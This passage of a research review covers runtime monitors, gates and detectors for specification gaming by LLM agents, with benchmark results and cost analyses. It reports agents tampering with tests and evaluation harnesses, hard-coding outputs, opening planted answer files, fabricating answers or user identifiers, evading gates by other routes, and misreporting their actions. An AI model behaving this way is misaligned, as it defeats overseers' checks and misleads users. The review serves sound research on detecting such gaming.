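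*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that intervenes while the model is still generating a tool call. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. Once the model has written a call, a solver checks whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with that call added. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can go back to an earlier point in the text and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give access to all the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt for a new call from scratch.

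They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One shop rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt but still tried to refund a credit-card purchase to PayPal because the user insisted. The table gives results for the 115 ordinary shop tasks.

| Model | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without | Completed the task within the rules, with |
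|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Kamath and colleagues' soundness theorem predicts the 100% figures, so the completion rates are more informative. But a task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the rules, so Qwen3-32B could not have scored above 37.7% without Agent-C, however many customers it helped. Part of its improvement with Agent-C comes from this definition of completion.

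These experiments test compliance with known procedures, so they are only indirect evidence about gaming. A policy document lists the forbidden actions, and the user often requests them. But an agent that games a metric may use a method that nobody thought to forbid.

### What agents do after a block

An agent may respond to a refusal by correcting its mistake, repeating the request or looking for another way to do the same thing. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways for a gate to handle violations on synthetic workflows, in which agents had to call arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. They ran seven models 360 times in each condition. One method, block-and-warn, stops a violating call and issues a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. With block-and-warn, average compliance rose for five models, including from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and fell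 slightly for the other two.

The stricter condition ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Under it, three models complied less than they had with no enforcement, because ending the run took away their chance to recover. Most of the violations appear to have been mistakes, since the agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Block-and-warn would be weak protection against deliberate gaming, because an agent trying to edit a test could do so by repeating the request. It could still help detect gaming, since a request repeated after a warning is harder to explain as a mistake.

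Refusing a call without suggesting an alternative can leave an agent stuck. Anand and colleagues found that agents under other guards often kept repeating blocked calls. Their system treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, and works out in advance which calls are unsafe at each point and which make progress. When it blocks a travel booking because the agent hasn't checked the distance, it returns an instruction to check the distance first. On one set of airline tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%.

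In the travel example, agents also did something close to specification gaming. The company allows business class only for an urgent reason, and agents without the shield often invented one. Anand and colleagues' system takes the reason from the user's request, so the agent can't meet the condition just by claiming to have a reason.

Blocking an action can even help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which checks before each action raised task success by preventing silent changes to the data that would have made the task impossible.

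Other agents find a way around the block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or took a different unsafe route after a gate blocked the first. Ray measured the overall effect by running an agent with and without a gate on tasks that contained planted attacks. On 389 matched tasks, a strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was present. A more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes this as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next.

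Logs from runs where nothing was blocked can't show how well a gate will work. Ray constructs two systems that produce identical logs when nothing is blocked, but after a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. This limits what developers can learn from replaying old logs, as Xiao and colleagues did with AgentDojo, because a replay has to end at the first block.

If a gate stops the coding agent from editing the failing test, the agent's obvious workaround is to hard-code the expected output, as in trace B. The test-file rule and the claim rule both allow this, so the gate would then replace gaming that the monitor catches with gaming that it misses. A developer who sees fewer completed violations after installing a gate should therefore check what the agents did after each refusal.

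### Using the monitor as a reward

A developer can also use the monitor's output as a reward in reinforcement learning, to try to make an agent less inclined to break the rules. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 when the trace satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. On a long task, the agent may fail thousands of times before it gets any reward, so it has very little to learn from.

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) build monitors that give partial credit at every step. Each predicate has a value from 0 to 1 instead of being true or false. As in signal temporal logic, "always" takes the lowest value so far and "eventually" the highest. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, `balanced` is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of about 12 degrees. If the pole tilts by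 6 degrees at any point, the value of "always balanced" is at most about one half from then on.

Their monitors treat safety rules more strictly. Once the agent violates one, the reward stays at zero or below for the rest of the run, so the agent can't make up for the violation by doing well later.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 small environments. Their partial credit led to better average task completion than true-or-false rewards in 11 environments, but beat the hand-written rewards in only three, one of them by just 0.1 percentage points. The agents did not see the completion measure during training. In CartPole, however, that measure was the average of the same two quantities that the reward used, so it could not reveal an agent that scored well on them while missing what the designer wanted.

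Elkoussy and Perez trained a language model on a compliance score, which is the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies. The score made up half of the reward. The rest came in equal parts from the correctness of the answer and the trace's similarity to a reference solution. On the full benchmark of 360 tasks, the trained Qwen3-4B model improved considerably:

| | Before training | After training |
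|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Average compliance score | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Tool calls per task | 50.5 | 9.1 |

It also improved on workflow types absent from its training. Because the reward had three parts, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the temporal rules.

### When the rule becomes the metric

When an agent is rewarded for following a monitor's rules, those rules become part of the metric, and training can favour any gaming they miss. Neither of these papers reports an agent that learned to game its temporal rules. But Tan's model learned to exploit weak contracts when a formal verifier supplied the reward, and a temporal monitor can be exploited in the same way if its rules leave gaps.

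Elkoussy and Perez's rule requires every name in an answer to appear in some tool's output. An agent can satisfy it by refusing to answer, because a refusal mentions no names. When they told agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the larger models' additional compliance came from refusals. They did not train on this rule alone, but a developer who did would reward agents for refusing to answer.

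A weighted score can also let an agent gain more from a violation than it loses. Suppose a coding agent's reward has the same three parts, with passing the tests in place of a correct answer, and the test-file rule carries a tenth of the compliance weight. Editing the test would subtract 0.05 from the agent's reward and could add as much as 0.25. Adalat and Belardinelli's treatment of safety rules avoids this trade-off if the monitor detects the edit.

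Partial credit can distort even a correct rule. Suppose the CoastRunners boat is trained on "the boat eventually finishes", and the value of `finish` is the share of the course it has completed. At 90% of the course, the boat earns a reward of 0.9 at every step. If crossing the line ends the race, finishing earns a single reward of 1, while circling for another 100 steps earns 90, so the boat again has a reason not to finish. Rewarding only increases in progress removes that incentive, because circling then earns nothing.

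Training on a rule also makes a clean record harder to interpret. If a developer has never rewarded an agent for satisfying the test-file rule, an absence of violations is fairly good evidence that the agent isn't inclined to edit tests. An agent trained on the rule may have learned to leave tests alone, or to change them in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Developers can keep some rules out of the reward and use them only for detection, as *EvilGenie* keeps some tests hidden from the agent.

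## What does monitoring cost?

A gate makes the agent wait for a verdict before each action, and someone has to investigate the alarms that any monitor raises. For AI agents, the wait is usually negligible unless the monitor runs a model. The time people spend on alarms and rules can be a far greater burden.

### Four costs on the machine

A monitoring system spends time recording events, grounding predicates and advancing each monitor to its next state. If it works as a gate, it also holds the action until the verdict arrives.

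| Cost | Longer trace | More rules | More data values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an event | no change per event | more only if the new rules need new fields | larger contents take longer to copy |
| Grounding predicates | no change per event, if a program does it from the current event and a few stored values | one more test for each new predicate | more text to search |
| Advancing the monitors | no change per event | grows in proportion | one copy of the monitor for each combination of values |
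| Waiting for a verdict | no change per action | the slowest monitor if they run in parallel, the sum if they run in turn | grows with the two costs above |

If a monitor does the same amount of computation for each event, its total computation is proportional to the length of the run. Xiao and colleagues achieve this with formula progression. A language model that rereads the whole log after every event reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 events over a run of 100, while an ordinary monitor reads 100.

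Data values can also make a monitor's overhead rise quickly. To check that each deletion has its own approval, the monitor has to keep a separate state for each record. A rule that relates customers to orders may need a state for every customer-order pair in the trace.

### Monitoring Java programs

Most of the detailed measurements come from Java. *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011) tested five rules on programs from DaCapo, a standard benchmark. One was the rule about calling `hasNext` before `next`. Another forbids changing a collection while going through it, and needs a monitor for each pair of a collection and an iterator, the object that tracks the program's place in the collection.

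Jin and colleagues' tool increased running time by 15% on average, compared with 33% and 142% for two earlier tools. With all five rules active, nine of the 15 programs slowed by 6% or less. But one program, bloat, took almost 11 times as long, and its peak memory rose from 5 to 341 megabytes. Bloat creates about 940,000 iterators, and one rule produced 161 million events. The tool saved time mainly by deleting monitors that could no longer report anything, since a program can't misuse an iterator it has discarded. Jin and colleagues deliberately chose expensive combinations of rules and programs. Four other rules never added more than 5% to running time.

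Monitoring slows short test runs by a larger factor than long ones. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, ran the tests of 1,544 open-source projects while checking 160 rules about the standard Java library. Monitoring made the tests take 23.6 times as long on average and added 28.7 hours in one project. But the median project's tests took only two seconds without monitoring, and the median delay was 19 seconds.

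Instrumentation took 60.5% of the total monitoring time. A program that runs for weeks spends this time once, at start-up, but a test suite may spend it on every run, as may an evaluation that starts each agent in a fresh sandbox. Most of the checking was also redundant for finding bugs, because only 0.13% of the 3.4 billion recorded traces were unique.

### Why some contracts slow programs a hundredfold

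Contracts inside a program can slow it down considerably because they may be triggered millions of times. *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues, 2016) measured this slowdown in Typed Racket, a language that lets programmers add type declarations one module at a time. When a typed module uses an untyped one, the language inserts contracts to check the values that pass between them.

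Researchers timed every combination of typed and untyped modules in 12 programs. In four of the programs, the slowest combination took more than 100 times as long as the version with no types. One of these four programs finds the longest piece of text that two strings share. It ran about 30% faster with types in all six of its modules than with none, but 88 times slower with types in only one particular module, because that module constantly exchanged data with the others and each exchange triggered a check.

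Checking time also depends on the size of the data. In a typesetting program, validating lists took 93% of the contract-checking time. A check can easily take longer than the function it protects. Finding a name in a sorted list of a million names takes about 20 comparisons, but confirming that the list is sorted takes 999,999.

Contracts on functions add further overhead, because the monitor checks later calls through a wrapper around the function. If the function crosses the boundary between modules repeatedly, the wrappers can pile up and repeat the same checks. The compiler also has to allow for wrappers, which prevents it from generating some faster code.

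Some of this overhead is avoidable. About a fifth of the checking time was spent confirming that yes-or-no functions had returned true or false. *Sound gradual typing: only mostly dead*, a reply to Takikawa and colleagues, describes a compiler that greatly reduced the overhead, and in many cases eliminated it, by optimising programs as they run. Developers who want postconditions on agent-written code can also run the slowest checks only during testing, but they will then miss violations that first occur after deployment.

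### Monitoring AI agents

An agent's tool calls produce far fewer events than a Java program's inner loops. The published timings measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. AgenticRV is Ferrando's system of adapters.

| System | Time | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent on AgentDojo logs | 0.16 ms per call | grounding and 8 to 14 contracts | the agent's response to a block |
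| ContrAgent on live SOPBench tasks | 0.135 s extra per task | everything that lengthened the task | a breakdown of the causes |
| AgenticRV around one tool | 0.57 ms per call with one monitor, 1.17 ms with eight | the tool itself, recording and passing events to monitors | the monitors' own computation, network delays and parallel requests |
| Agent-C on customer-service tasks | 147 s extra per task | solver queries and regenerated calls | a separate figure for the solver |

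For comparison, Xiao and colleagues estimate that a classifier takes about 50 ms per call and a language-model filter about 500 ms, but they measured only ContrAgent. ContrAgent's time per call depended less on the number of contracts than on what they had to check. A SOPBench call with 38 to 65 contracts took 0.10 ms, less than an AgentDojo call with far fewer, probably because the AgentDojo contracts have to search tool outputs for matching values.

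An unguarded SOPBench task took a median of 1.96 seconds. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds (7%), while a second language model checking each call added 1.34 seconds (68%). Each ContrAgent check took 0.10 ms, so it would take about 1,400 checks to add 0.135 seconds. Most of the extra time must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from model calls the agent made after ContrAgent blocked a call.

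AgenticRV's tests used monitors that returned an answer immediately, so they measure only the time added by the surrounding software. The first monitor added 0.28 ms to a tool call, and each further one added about 0.08 ms. For an event with 256 kilobytes of content, passing all of it to the monitor took 0.25 ms longer than ignoring the event. Computing a hash, as a monitor might do to detect a changed test file, took 0.75 ms longer. Monitoring made one minimal workflow take six times as long, but this added only 1.1 ms.

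Agent-C is much slower. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guard and 494 seconds with a second model as judge. Its solver checks a formula that grows with the trace. The solver reuses earlier work to save time, and Kamath and colleagues allowed it up to two minutes per query. The 147 extra seconds compared with no guard may also include work on tasks that the agent would otherwise have abandoned or failed.

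Rejected calls also use tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-8B discarded an average of 18 tokens per invocation when Agent-C could backtrack within a call, and 257 when Agent-C had to prompt for a new call.

### When monitor speed matters

If an agent makes 100 tool calls and its model takes two seconds to produce each one, the model takes 200 seconds in total.

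| Check before each tool call | Time per check | Added to the run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | 0.16 ms | 0.016 s | 0.008% |
| AgenticRV with eight trivial monitors | 1.17 ms | 0.12 s | 0.06% |
| Classifier | 50 ms | 5 s | 2.5% |
| Language-model filter | 500 ms | 50 s | 25% |

ContrAgent is already so fast that a tenfold speedup would make no noticeable difference. But a formal monitor loses most of its speed advantage if it needs a language model to ground a predicate at every event, because labeling each event may then take about as long as running the language-model filter.

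Speed matters more when the monitor has many events to check. A single build command can open 10,000 files. Checking them all would take 1.6 seconds at 0.16 ms per check, but 83 minutes at half a second per check. Checking an archive of a million runs with 100 calls each would take 4.4 hours of computing time at the faster speed and 579 days at the slower one.

A shared limit can also create a queue. If many agents draw on one refund budget, the gate has to decide on their requests one at a time. A filter that takes half a second per request can handle at most two requests per second, however many agents are waiting, while one that takes 0.16 ms can handle at most about 6,000.

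### The human cost of false alarms

Even a small false-alarm rate can produce a lot of work if most runs are honest. Let b be the share of runs that involve gaming, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a day, its monitor catches 75% of gaming, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm. The first row below uses a gaming rate of 2%, roughly Zhang's figure for severe overstatements of success. The false-alarm rates of 1% and 4.5% come from Xiao and colleagues' replay of SOPBench runs from 23 models, where the rate was below 1% for 19 models and 4.5% for the worst.

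| Gaming rate | False-alarm rate | Gaming caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 150 | 98 | 60% | 41 hours |
| 2% | 4.5% | 150 | 441 | 25% | 99 hours |
| 0.1% | 1% | 7.5 | 100 | 7% | 18 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.5 | 10 | 43% | 3 hours |

If agents game less often, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false, even though the monitor hasn't changed. In the third row, reviewers read about 13 false alarms for every real one, and may start dismissing alarms without looking closely. Adding rules can also increase the share of false alarms. If 50 rules each flag 1% of honest runs independently, together they flag about 40% of them.

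Ten minutes per alarm may be too low an estimate. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs during Runtime Verification?*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues monitored the tests of 200 Java projects and inspected 852 violations. Inspecting them and submitting fixes took about 1,200 hours, or 1.4 hours per violation. At that rate, the 248 daily alarms in the first row would need more than 40 full-time reviewers. Reviewing an agent's alarms may take less time, because the Java figure includes preparing fixes and an agent's log may be quicker to read than an unfamiliar codebase.

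The team inspected 652 violations of hand-written rules in Java programs and found that 83% were false alarms, as were 98% of the 200 violations they inspected of rules that software had inferred from past runs. But developers fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 bugs that the team reported.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

A few bad rules can cause most of the alarms. Just 21 of the 182 hand-written Java rules produced 88% of the 5,263 violations. Legunsen and colleagues judged those 21 broken because they either could not find real bugs or were certain to raise false alarms, so they did not inspect the remaining violations of those rules. Removing such rules saves far more labour than making the monitor faster.

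There is little data on how long it takes to write rules for AI agents. Ferrando gives lines of code instead of hours. For one incident-response workflow, the code that turns events into predicates took 57 lines, a helper to classify them took 15, and the connection to the external monitor took 76. The developer also had to choose which 17 data fields the monitor would receive.

Language models can help write the rules and contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules from the shop's policy, and Qwen3-8B completed the same share of tasks with them as with the hand-written rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. Xiao and colleagues also used a language model to write contracts, but people reviewed them before use, and they don't report how long the review took.

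Some later changes to a monitor take more work than others. Adding a rule about data the monitor already receives takes little work beyond writing the rule. If a new rule depends on something the system doesn't yet record, a developer may also have to change the instrumentation. Changing which events a monitor receives can alter what existing rules mean, so someone has to check those rules again.

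## How much gaming have formal checkers found in AI agents?

Formal checkers have found that AI agents often break rules in runs that get full scores, but many of these violations are harmless mistakes. The clearest counts of gaming come from much simpler checks, such as testing whether an agent opened a planted answer file.

### Full marks despite broken rules

Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents have a written policy to follow, but they are scored on whether the database ends in the right state and whether they told the customer the right things. An agent can therefore ignore parts of the policy and still get full marks.

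Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, looked for such cases with a tool called AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and then to judge whether each trace follows them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

In one perfect run, a customer had seven flight reservations and asked the agent to cancel any that clashed. The agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex flagged the agent for sending text alongside tool calls, for remarking that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. The airline's policy forbids simultaneous messages and subjective comments, but the requirement for a final lookup comes from a plan that AgentPex's language model wrote when it predicted how the agent should do the task.

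AgentPex uses a language model to give verdicts, so it isn't a formal checker. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to run a deterministic check on 4,464 τ²-bench traces. They checked the 37 policy rules that a program can decide from the names, arguments and order of tool calls, and left out rules that depend on facts in the database.

Each agent attempted each task four times. The first number in each table cell is the share of tasks in which all four attempts reached the right outcome. The second is the share in which all four also followed every rule.

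| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

All four models date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The zeros for Claude 3.7 still show how much one rule can affect a result like this.

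### The effect of one formatting rule

All three policies forbid the agent from messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's passing runs broke this rule, so the model had almost no chance of completing a task four times without a violation. Xiao and colleagues also calculated the results without this rule.

| Claude 3.7, all four attempts | Shop | Airline | Telecoms |
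|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 59.6% | 36.0% | 25.4% |
| Right outcome, all 37 rules followed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right outcome, all rules followed except the formatting rule | 59% | 26% | 19% |

The other rules made almost no difference in the retail domain, but in the airline and telecoms domains they still disqualified about a quarter of the tasks that Claude 3.7 completed reliably.

The same formatting rule accounts for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 flagged runs with perfect scores would still be flagged without that rule, so nobody can correct the 83% figure in the same way.

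The rule also distorts comparisons between models. AgentPex found 29 violations of it by GPT-4.1 and none by o4-mini. Yet o4-mini changed customers' accounts without the required identity check seven times, and the other two models never did. A count that treated all violations alike would make o4-mini look much safer than Claude. AgentPex can also penalise one action twice, because the rules it extracts sometimes overlap.

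### Slips, mistakes and gaming

Breaking a rule isn't enough to show gaming. Sending text alongside a tool call barely affects the customer, and the agent would have scored the same if it had waited a turn. But an identity check protects customers from strangers who want to change their accounts, so a run that skips it and still gets full marks satisfies the metric while violating the intent.

Other violations are harder to classify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did a sum itself, such as $248 + $259 = $507, although its instructions required a calculator tool. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that when the answer is right, this can look more like a sensible shortcut than a fault. A trace alone can't show whether the agent broke the rule on purpose, despite what their paper's title suggests.

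Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right outcome but violates proper procedure along the way. Their March 2026 study used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge. A success counted as corrupt if the agent failed any of six tests:

- It followed the policy.
- It described the policy accurately.
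- It reported data accurately.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Shop: success rate | Shop: corrupt share of successes | Airline: success rate | Airline: corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 76% | 40% | 78% |

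Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks when only outcomes counted, but fell behind it once corrupt successes were excluded. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They reviewed only flagged runs, so their check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have favoured it.

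Many of the corrupt successes look like mistakes. Mistral Large 3's most common fault in the airline tasks was misreporting data, such as by giving wrong refund totals or inventing flight details. GPT-5 often promised to do something once the customer had agreed, then never made the tool call. These runs can meet the definition of gaming used here, because the agent got full marks while misleading the customer. But inventing a flight detail didn't raise the score, so it isn't evidence that the agent was exploiting the metric.

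Some passes resulted from a flaw in the benchmark. The simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent passed without having a chance to carry it out.

### Exploits planted in advance

Planted exploits allow a more direct count of gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds four kinds to 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship.

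| Planted exploit | What triggers the flag | Average rate across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer file | the agent opens a hidden file containing the solution | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game | the agent makes use of the bug | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | the agent reads them in a leaked file | 17.5% |
| Opponent's input | the agent writes text that the opponent will receive | 3.8% |

In Wordle, for example, the planted bug makes the game accept a guess that is too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. Each check can be written in LTL as `G ¬exploit`, meaning "the agent never uses the exploit". The rule is trivial, and because the researchers planted the exploit themselves, the program can evaluate the predicate exactly.

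The rate averaged 17.2% over the four exploits, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each run was three games in a row and counted toward the rate if the agent used an exploit in any of them. The samples were small. Each model had at most 25 runs with a planted bug, so the gap between GPT-5.4's 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 36% on that exploit was two runs.

These rates measure how often agents try an exploit when one is available, not how often they find one in ordinary work. They include failed attempts, because the checkers flag an agent that opens the answer file even if it then loses the game. They leave out any exploit that nobody planted.

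Even an exact flag may not show whether the agent was gaming the task. The Wordle instructions don't forbid reading other files, so an agent might open the answer file out of curiosity. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, a weak model could trigger the flag by making an illegal move by mistake.

Two observations suggest that much of the behaviour was deliberate. In some runs, the model stated the game's rules in its reasoning before breaking them. In Wordle runs of ten games, a model that had used the answer file once almost always used it again. Models also used exploits more often on harder puzzles, and instructions that explicitly prohibited hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

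*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks for gaming without planting an exploit. In most of the cases it finds, the agent fabricates an answer, submitting a value that matches the reference answer but appears in nothing the agent read and in no output from code it ran. Elkoussy and Perez use a similar rule, which requires every name in an answer to appear in some tool's output. On 97 tasks, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached answers without doing the work in about one in eight runs, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs.

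To test the detector, researchers inserted the correct value into runs it had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which the value had no source, and two of the 45 in which executed code had written the value. A hand check also confirmed all 63 gaming verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-Sol. But most of the detector's verdicts depend on a language-model judge, so the detector is only partly a formal checker.

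### Shortcuts in software repositories

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, looked for gaming in coding tasks built from real GitHub projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the team's automated review of training runs by a model called Qwen-Turbo. The table covers six of the seven behaviours the team counted. The last column shows the share of all runs in which the agent behaved that way and passed, calculated by multiplying each behaviour's frequency by its pass rate.

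| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs | Behaved this way and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness, the scripts that run the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.4% |
| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 15.5% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 11.9% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | 3.1% |
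| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |

Overall, 60.0% of runs passed. Runs with test tampering, harness tampering or overfitting passed less often, but this doesn't prove that the shortcuts were useless, because an agent may tamper mainly when it is already stuck. The Qwen Team had also blocked some known shortcuts beforehand, for example by deleting later commits that might reveal the fix. Retrieving the solution had the strongest positive correlation with success, though all the correlations were weak.

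Overfitting to visible tests was the most common of these behaviours. It is also one of the hardest to express as a predicate, because deciding whether a solution overfits requires a judgement about what the code should do.

The Qwen Team then used a monitor during reinforcement learning. It searched each run's log for suspicious patterns, such as the agent looking for the original pull request or opening the merged fix, and penalised runs that matched. Each pattern amounts to a rule that a certain event must never happen, although the team doesn't write these rules in temporal logic. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

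| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at total passes would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although about two fifths of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. The improvement is harder to measure than it appears from the table, because the monitor used to penalize shortcuts in training was also used to count clean passes. If a pass used only shortcuts outside the monitor's patterns, it was counted as clean. To reduce this problem, the Qwen Team had an AI reviewer read new runs after each stretch of training and added any recurring shortcuts to the patterns.

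### False alarms from rules and from judges

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. R-Judge covers safety risks in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about gaming. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records (its recall) and missed about 39. Of the records it flagged, 97% were unsafe (its precision) and about eight were safe.

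ContrAgent's F1 score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o. AgentAuditor, which gives a language-model judge access to a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent. According to Xiao and colleagues, recognizing the unsafe records that ContrAgent missed required interpreting meaning, which a deterministic check of tool calls can't do.

Language-model judges can catch more gaming than formal checkers but may raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a November 2026 study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agent logs. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the alarms were real.

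That figure can't be compared directly with ContrAgent's 97%, because more than half of the R-Judge records are unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe, and ContrAgent's recall and false-alarm rate of about 3% stayed the same, only 37% of its alarms would be real. These results therefore don't show that formal rules produce fewer false alarms than language-model auditors.

Honest failures may cause some false alarms, because an agent that tries several odd fixes and still fails can look as if it is trying to cheat. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. It found that a more capable language model was better at telling honest failure from reward hacking.

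Judges and rules also often check for different things. The judge's prompt in *RH-Detect* covers everything from tampering with tests to flattering the evaluator. A test-file rule covers only test tampering, so a lower detection rate for the rule might reflect its narrower scope.

### Rules and learned detectors on the same data

None of these studies compares a temporal-logic monitor with a learned detector on the same gaming data. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its detector, HackTrace, combines the internal states that a coding model computes as it writes with features of the finished code and tests. The study compares HackTrace with several simpler detectors, including a flag that records only whether the test file changed, which is similar to the test-file rule.

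The model, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and could edit the tests only in some runs. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen gaming run above an honest run on the same problem. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
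| Flag for a changed test file | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| Classifier with 15 features of the test edits | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| The same, with 7 features for test values in the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Best single detector using only the internal states from writing the code | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| HackTrace | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

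When the agent could edit the tests, the flag did much better than the language-model judge. When the tests were read-only, the flag was never true, so it did no better than chance, while the judge was almost perfect. These two cases correspond to trace A, in which the agent edits a test, and trace B, in which it hard-codes the outputs.

When the tests were editable, the flag's errors were probably mostly false alarms. About 98% of the shortcuts in that setting changed the tests, so the flag would have missed few of them, but it can't distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones.

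The seven extra features detect inputs and outputs from the visible tests that appear in the agent's files. Adding them raised the score on read-only tests from 0.500 to 0.973. They work much like the rule against hard-coding expected outputs, except that the classifier learns how much weight to give each feature. HackTrace improved on this classifier by only 0.012 overall, and it needs access to the model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

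The labels may favour some detectors, because the GPT-5.4 judge that assigned most of the labels could see the same comparison of the old and new tests that the 15 features describe. A human check of 305 runs confirmed 97% of their labels.

The prompts are a bigger concern. They told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version also said that code that recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as success. The read-only instructions therefore allowed hard-coding, so it is doubtful that those runs were gaming at all. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission, the share of read-only runs with a shortcut fell from about 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, the rate stayed about as high, at 19.5%, after they removed "by any means necessary".

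They also used some of the detectors as penalties in reinforcement learning. A detector based on the words in the files soon became useless because the model learned to cheat in code with few comments. The detector's AUC on the model's passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The classifier with all 22 features kept working for all 240 training steps, with cheating in 1.2% of passing solutions. With only the seven features for test values, cheating was still at 10.5% after 120 steps.

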